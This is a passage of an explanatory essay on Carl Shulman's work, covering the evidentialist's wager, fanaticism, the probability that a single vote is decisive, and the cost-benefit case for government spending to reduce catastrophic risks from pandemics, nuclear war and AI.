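How much is at stake in a choice can also depend on which theory of rational choice you use. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by MacAskill, Vallinder, Shulman and colleagues, describes a choice involving two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put ten doses in B if she predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise has left it empty.

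Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in B and the other box adds a life. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it indicates. Taking B alone is strong evidence that B is full, so the expected number of lives is 9.9, against 1.1 for taking both. The options therefore differ by 8.8 lives on the evidential theory and by 1 on the causal theory. Shulman had already noted that such ratios matter in a 2013 post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb’s problem*. Someone with 10% credence in theories that recommend taking one box may reasonably do so when that box could hold a thousand times as much as the other, but not when it could hold only twice as much.

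With only 1% credence in the evidential theory, 8.8 lives are not enough. But the universe probably contains many people who reason as you do and face similar choices. Your taking one box is evidence that they will too, and the evidential theory counts that in favor of taking one box. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that the evidential stakes need to rise by a factor of 11.25. If learning that you took one box raises the probability that each of these people does by only one percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough. The causal stakes do not change, because your choice does not affect what these people do.

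Comparing the two decision theories is easier than comparing moral theories, because they can share a single measure of how good outcomes are and differ only in the probabilities they use. The paper contrasts this with comparing the average and total views. If those views are set to agree in a world of one person, then in a world of n people an extra unit of welfare for everyone is n times as valuable on the total view, so the total view will nearly always determine the choice. The wager, by contrast, can sometimes favor causal decision theory. For example, if an evil twin faces a half-sized version of your problem and uses the winnings to undo your good work, the evidential stakes fall by half.

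The argument still assumes that we should hedge between theories, but someone could instead act on the single theory they find most plausible. And if we need another theory to weigh the first two, we may be uncertain about that one too, and so on. The authors call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

### Fanaticism

In an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in evidential decision theory above zero is enough for the wager. Philosophers call this kind of result fanatical because a large enough payoff can outweigh a certain good, however small the payoff's probability. MacAskill has the same worry about letting a very small credence in a high-stakes comparison between theories settle a moral question. In the example of the fund, the 40% credence in the total view is far larger than that. But if the fund counted in lives,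 even a credence as small as one in 10^25 would lead it to choose Safety.

One reply is to limit how much value any outcome can have. If the limit is equivalent to 10^15 lives, a one in 10^20 chance is worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life, whatever the mugger promises. The drawback appears in a series of swaps that starts with a sure way to save a million lives. We swap it for a 99% chance of saving ten million, then a 98% chance of saving a hundred million, and so on, each time giving up a hundredth of the remaining probability for ten times as many lives. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 5,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10^21. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas have built a paradox from sequences of this kind. If value is bounded, we must refuse a swap at some point, and eventually we would not give up a hundredth of our chance even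 for a trillion times as many lives. A limit on the value of the whole universe would also support the leaders in "Our Surprising History".

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But we can divide almost any event into narrower versions until each falls below the threshold, so the rule needs a principled way of grouping outcomes. It can also fail when many people follow it. If a billion people each ignore an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 63%.

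A limit on value and a probability threshold both have drawbacks, but accepting fanaticism means paying the mugger. The limit looks somewhat better because it does not depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. It would have to apply between moral theories as well as within them, since otherwise a theory with no limit could still dominate the others.

### Voting and other small chances

People sometimes act reasonably on chances far below one in a million. In Shulman's September 2010 post *Politics as Charity*, a cheese lover would lose $20,000 from a new dairy tariff and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote against it, so voting is worth two cents to her. An altruist would also count the benefits to everyone else. Shulman quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's rough calculation that a 1 in 100 million chance of securing a trillion-dollar public benefit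 is worth $10,000, though Shulman does not endorse the trillion-dollar figure.

These chances are small, but we can estimate them. In a follow-up that November, Shulman examined a model that treats each vote as a coin toss. With 100 million voters and an exactly fair coin, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 12,500. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the chance falls below 10^-8,000. Both figures assume we know the coin's bias exactly. If every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1 in 100 million, and estimates from real elections are much closer to this last figure. Gelman and colleagues put an average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election at 1 in 60 million. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman attributes figures like 10^-90 partly to innumeracy.

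Shulman adds that when a model gives a very low probability, the chance that the model is wrong matters more. If a model gives 10^-90, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 10^-8, the overall probability is about 10^-14.

A small chance of a large benefit does not by itself make an action worthwhile. Shulman assumes that one vote has a 1 in 25 million chance of deciding a close election and that gaining a vote costs between $50 and $5,000. He calculates that campaign donations then beat a charity that saves a life for $3,000 only if the better candidate's victory does as much good as preventing between 400,000 and 40 million malaria deaths, depending on the cost per vote. Casting one's own vote costs less, and *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* argues that it is rational if the average social benefit of electing the better candidate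 is at least twice the cost of voting and the chance of being decisive is high enough.

Voting differs from Pascal's mugging in what happens when many people act. A single vote almost never changes an election, but 100 million votes together decide it. If everyone paid the mugger, the victims would be no more likely to exist. Work on extinction risk resembles voting when the whole programme has a realistic chance of success. If a billion dollars could cut the risk by one percentage point, the average dollar would cut it by one in 100 billion, and it would be strange to approve of the programme but dismiss every dollar in it. But if the whole programme has only a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of helping, the comparison with voting doesn't support it.

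## Can work on existential risk be justified without longtermism?

Shulman argues that the amount governments already pay to save lives justifies far more work on extinction risk, whatever one thinks about future people. The calculation in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* starts from the US government's willingness to spend up to $4 million, depending on the agency, to save one American. At that rate, saving all 330 million Americans would be worth about $1,300 trillion.

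Such a sum is dozens of times the country's annual output, so nobody could pay it, but nobody would need to. The $4 million is a value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend per death averted when it slightly lowers many people's risk of dying. A programme that cuts by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would kill all Americans averts 330,000 deaths on average. At $4 million each, that is worth about $1.3 trillion.

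The interview uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk over the next century is one in six. Removing a hundredth of that risk lowers it by 0.17 percentage points, which is worth $2.2 trillion. Shulman thinks well-spent money could achieve this at a benefit-cost ratio of more than 1,000 to 1, which implies a cost of about $2 billion. The benefit is the number of people multiplied by the value per life, the risk, and the share of the risk removed, so it changes in proportion to each.

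| Value per life | Risk over the century | Share of risk removed | Most the US should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 1 in 6 | 1% | $2.2 trillion |
| $11.8 million | 1 in 6 | 1% | $6.5 trillion |
| $4 million | 1 in 600 | 1% | $22 billion |
| $4 million | 1 in 600 | 0.01% | $220 million |

A $2 billion programme would still be worth funding if Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, but not if the expected reduction were also a hundred times too high.

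The $2.2 trillion covers a century of risk, which weakens it as an argument about people now alive. Most of today's Americans will die of other causes within that time, so many of the lives counted belong to people not yet born. A government would also discount the later benefits. If the risk is spread evenly over the hundred years, discounting at 3% a year reduces the $2.2 trillion to about $700 billion, and discounting at 7% reduces it to about $310 billion. Both figures are still far more than $2 billion.

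### Asteroids and floods

The jurist Richard Posner had already applied this kind of arithmetic to asteroids in his book *Catastrophe*. Insurance Journal (2017) reports that Posner valued a life at $2 million, so an impact that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. At a yearly probability of one in 250,000, the expected loss is $12 billion a year. According to the interview, arguments like this helped NASA get money to search for asteroids.

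Shulman estimates that an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a million centuries. If such an impact killed every American, the expected loss at $4 million a life would be only about $13 million a year. The impact Posner considers is 400 times as likely, and he also counts deaths in other countries. By this reckoning, most of the value of searching for asteroids comes from finding those that would not wipe us out.

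Shulman's May 2012 post *Economic growth: more costly disasters, better prevention* notes that earthquakes and hurricanes cost more than they used to because there is more for them to destroy. Growth therefore strengthens the case for any safeguard whose price is fixed or falling. Suppose a search for the largest asteroids costs $30 million a year. If a life is valued at $4 million, the search fails a cost-benefit test. At $11.8 million a life, the expected loss from these asteroids is $39 million a year, so the search passes. The argument works well for natural hazards, whose frequency does not depend on us. It is less reassuring about engineered diseases or AI, since growth may also make these dangers more likely.

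Shulman thinks governments have not done more, even if the sums favour it, because voters rarely think about infrequent disasters. Spending on flood defences rises after a great flood and falls as memories fade, although the yearly chance of a flood has not changed. The world prepared poorly for COVID-19, which caused more than 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion. Shulman expects it to do worse with threats that nobody has experienced. Incentives are also weak, because someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit.

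### A programme for one decade

Shulman and Thornley give a more careful version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, written for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. They consider the risk, over a single decade, of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

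The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The items they list come to $319.6 billion. About $300 billion of that is for biological threats and would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

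Shulman and Thornley think these measures would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their $517 billion share alone exceeds the cost. With figures Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

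This version also avoids most of the dispute in *Philosophers vs economists on discounting*, where Shulman objected to discounting welfare at a constant rate over very long periods. Even at an annual discount rate of 7%, a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value, so an economist who gives no weight to the year one million can still accept the programme.

Passing a government's test is easier than beating the best charities, though. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points saves at least 25 million lives worldwide, so doing it for $400 billion would cost up to $16,000 per life. If the cut is only 0.1 points, the cost could be $80,000 per life. On these figures, a donor who cares only about people now alive should usually fund bed nets.

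Parts of the programme could be much more cost-effective than the whole. If the $10 billion for AI cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save lives for at most $2,000 each. A comment on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a threshold of $234 billion per percentage point of existential risk, or $3,000 for each of 78 million lives. So some donors may need to care about future people to prioritize existential risk, but a government that already pays millions of dollars to save a life could justify the work at a much higher cost per life.

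### How far to trust the numbers

The 17% combines estimates of different things. Ord's figure for AI is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which could include a future where people live on without any control over it, so it might not involve 5 billion deaths. His pandemic figure understates the risk of that many deaths, because an engineered disease could kill most of humanity without ending its prospects. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Some researchers doubt that the smoke would cool the climate enough to cause a famine that large, and Shulman expects billions of deaths but fewer than the 5.5 billion in one estimate he and Thornley cite.

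More recent forecasts support the view that these risks are substantial, but they do not settle how large they are either. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Their definition includes a war in which two countries each detonate 50 weapons outside their own territory, which might kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley also combine two Metaculus forecasts to get a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen cuts the world's population by at least a tenth, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period before 2100.

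The estimates for AI are the most speculative. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, but in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had changed the answers by an implausible amount. In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman is asked how likely a forcible AI takeover is and says the answer would differ from day to day. In the 2000s, Shulman's answer might have been 10%, partly because Shulman expected much more time to prepare.

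There is even less evidence for the claimed reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is, but the estimate is still a judgement. They accept that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do. Another comment on the forum post expresses doubt that AI safety has many easy gains left, and says it is unclear whether past efforts, apart from building the field, have done more good than harm.

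With their cautious figures for discounting and the value of a life, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk per decade. If the true risk is a tenth as high, the programme has to remove a third of it to break even, which would be hard to do with grants and treaties. With $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it has to remove only about 13% of that lower risk. A moderately sceptical reader can therefore still support the programme, but someone who thinks the risks are a hundred times lower probably can't.

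The most secure part of Shulman and Thornley's case is a separate justification for their pandemic measures that does not depend on extinction or on forecasts of unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, reducing their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

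The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, argues that effective altruists overestimate existential risks. That criticism applies to the programme to the extent just calculated, but his argument in the paper *High Risk, Low Reward* does not. Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of ending history. If we survive this century, the expected value of what follows is v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises our chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × v, however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk, for example, is worth only half a century, because later centuries would be just as dangerous. This is a serious problem for claims of astronomical value, unless the danger will fall later. Shulman and Thornley don't count later centuries, so for them a higher risk means more lives to save.

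### What is left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why governments should not base their policy on strong longtermism. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The premise also gives those who accept it reason to demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that acted on it might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay for permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents are trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not keep such a government in office.

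Longtermism need not go that far. One can think it especially bad for a generation to bring humanity to an end, and worth much extra effort to prevent, without thinking that preventing it justifies unlimited sacrifice. But unlike cost-benefit analysis, this view does not determine where a government should stop spending. It might still persuade voters who find cost-benefit analysis dull or repellent. That is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's position, since a government can use cost-benefit analysis to decide what to fund even if other arguments win the public's support.

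They also argue that policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy based on strong longtermism, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further ones add less and less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

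"Almost as much" refers to probability here. If 10^38 lives depend on our survival, even a remaining risk of 0.01% means an expected loss of 10^34 lives, so a strong longtermist would not consider the gap small. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that no democracy would close the gap.

The two policies also lead to different priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, a hundred times higher. But if a full-scale nuclear war would kill five-ninths of the population and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, nuclear war causes more than a quarter as many expected deaths as AI. Cost-benefit analysis therefore gives much more weight to disasters that humanity would survive.

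Cost-benefit analysis justifies little spending on refuges, the shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because they would save only a small share of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them from what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. At $5 per American per year, refuges and similar projects would get $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists can try to persuade citizens to pay more. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences. Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists not to press governments, publicly or privately, to spend more than citizens are willing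 to pay, partly out of respect for other people's preferences.

Counting only living people could also favour faster AI development because, as in Bostrom's calculations, some of them would die during a delay. Causes other than an AI catastrophe will kill roughly 0.65% of living Americans a year over the next decade. If advanced AI would quickly end most of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.65 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. The proposed programme largely avoids this trade-off because it funds safety research rather than a pause. Nobody knows whether AI would save lives so quickly, either. But the trade-off is real, and Shulman and Thornley list cures for diseases among the benefits we might lose through very cautious regulation.

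### A change of mind?

Shulman was still arguing for a focus on the long-run future in 2013, which does not fit well with reading his blog as a move from astronomical waste to cost-benefit analysis after he found problems with the former. In *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, Beckstead and Shulman (2013) told a philanthropist that almost all the good we can do, from an impartial perspective, comes through influencing humanity's very long-run future. They wanted to investigate catastrophic risks partly because reducing them has an unusually clear connection with that future. They also wanted to look at immigration reform, forecasting, research integrity, and support for effective giving. An economist replied in the comments that with normal discounting, most of the money would go to relieving suffering now. Beckstead answered that one should discount for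 growth and uncertainty, but not simply because a benefit comes later.

In October 2018, Shulman estimated that saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago would have led to hundreds of additional lives by today, because populations were small and each person added to the growth of technology. Shulman took this as a sign that longtermist reasoning would have been sound even then, at least in some areas. The next post, *Flow-through effects of innovation through the ages* (2018), adds that people who worked on innovation in ancient times could have done far more good than those who gave direct aid. Shulman also warned that influence over how a later society behaves decays, so it is harder to pass on over long periods than the benefits of faster growth. This is a reason to be cautious about some longtermist projects, but not to ignore the future.

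The 2013 essay and the later work may differ mostly in their audience. A philanthropist can spend a private fortune on a contested moral view, while a democratic government spends its citizens' money. Shulman and Thornley make that distinction for governments, but applying it to the 2013 essay is an inference, as is any link between the posts on population ethics and the cost-benefit case. In the interview, Shulman says the main reason to prioritize existential risk is factual rather than philosophical, because the danger to people now alive is high and we can reduce it at a reasonable cost.

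Shulman makes a similar argument about space colonization in his blog post *Financial returns of interstellar colonization for the sedentary* (2018). He argues that sending probes to other stars could be a very profitable investment even at current interest rates, provided the probes can quickly build infrastructure and send back valuable information or goods. Ordinary self-interest would then support a project that people usually defend by appealing to the far future.

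There is some evidence that the argument has influenced others. One commenter on the forum post *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* calls the post a good demonstration that the case for reducing existential risk works without longtermism, and says it builds on Shulman's interview. The idea was not new, however. Shulman and Thornley cite as precedents Posner's 2004 book and a 2015 paper by Seth Baum, which argues that efforts to prevent catastrophes do not need to appeal to the far future.
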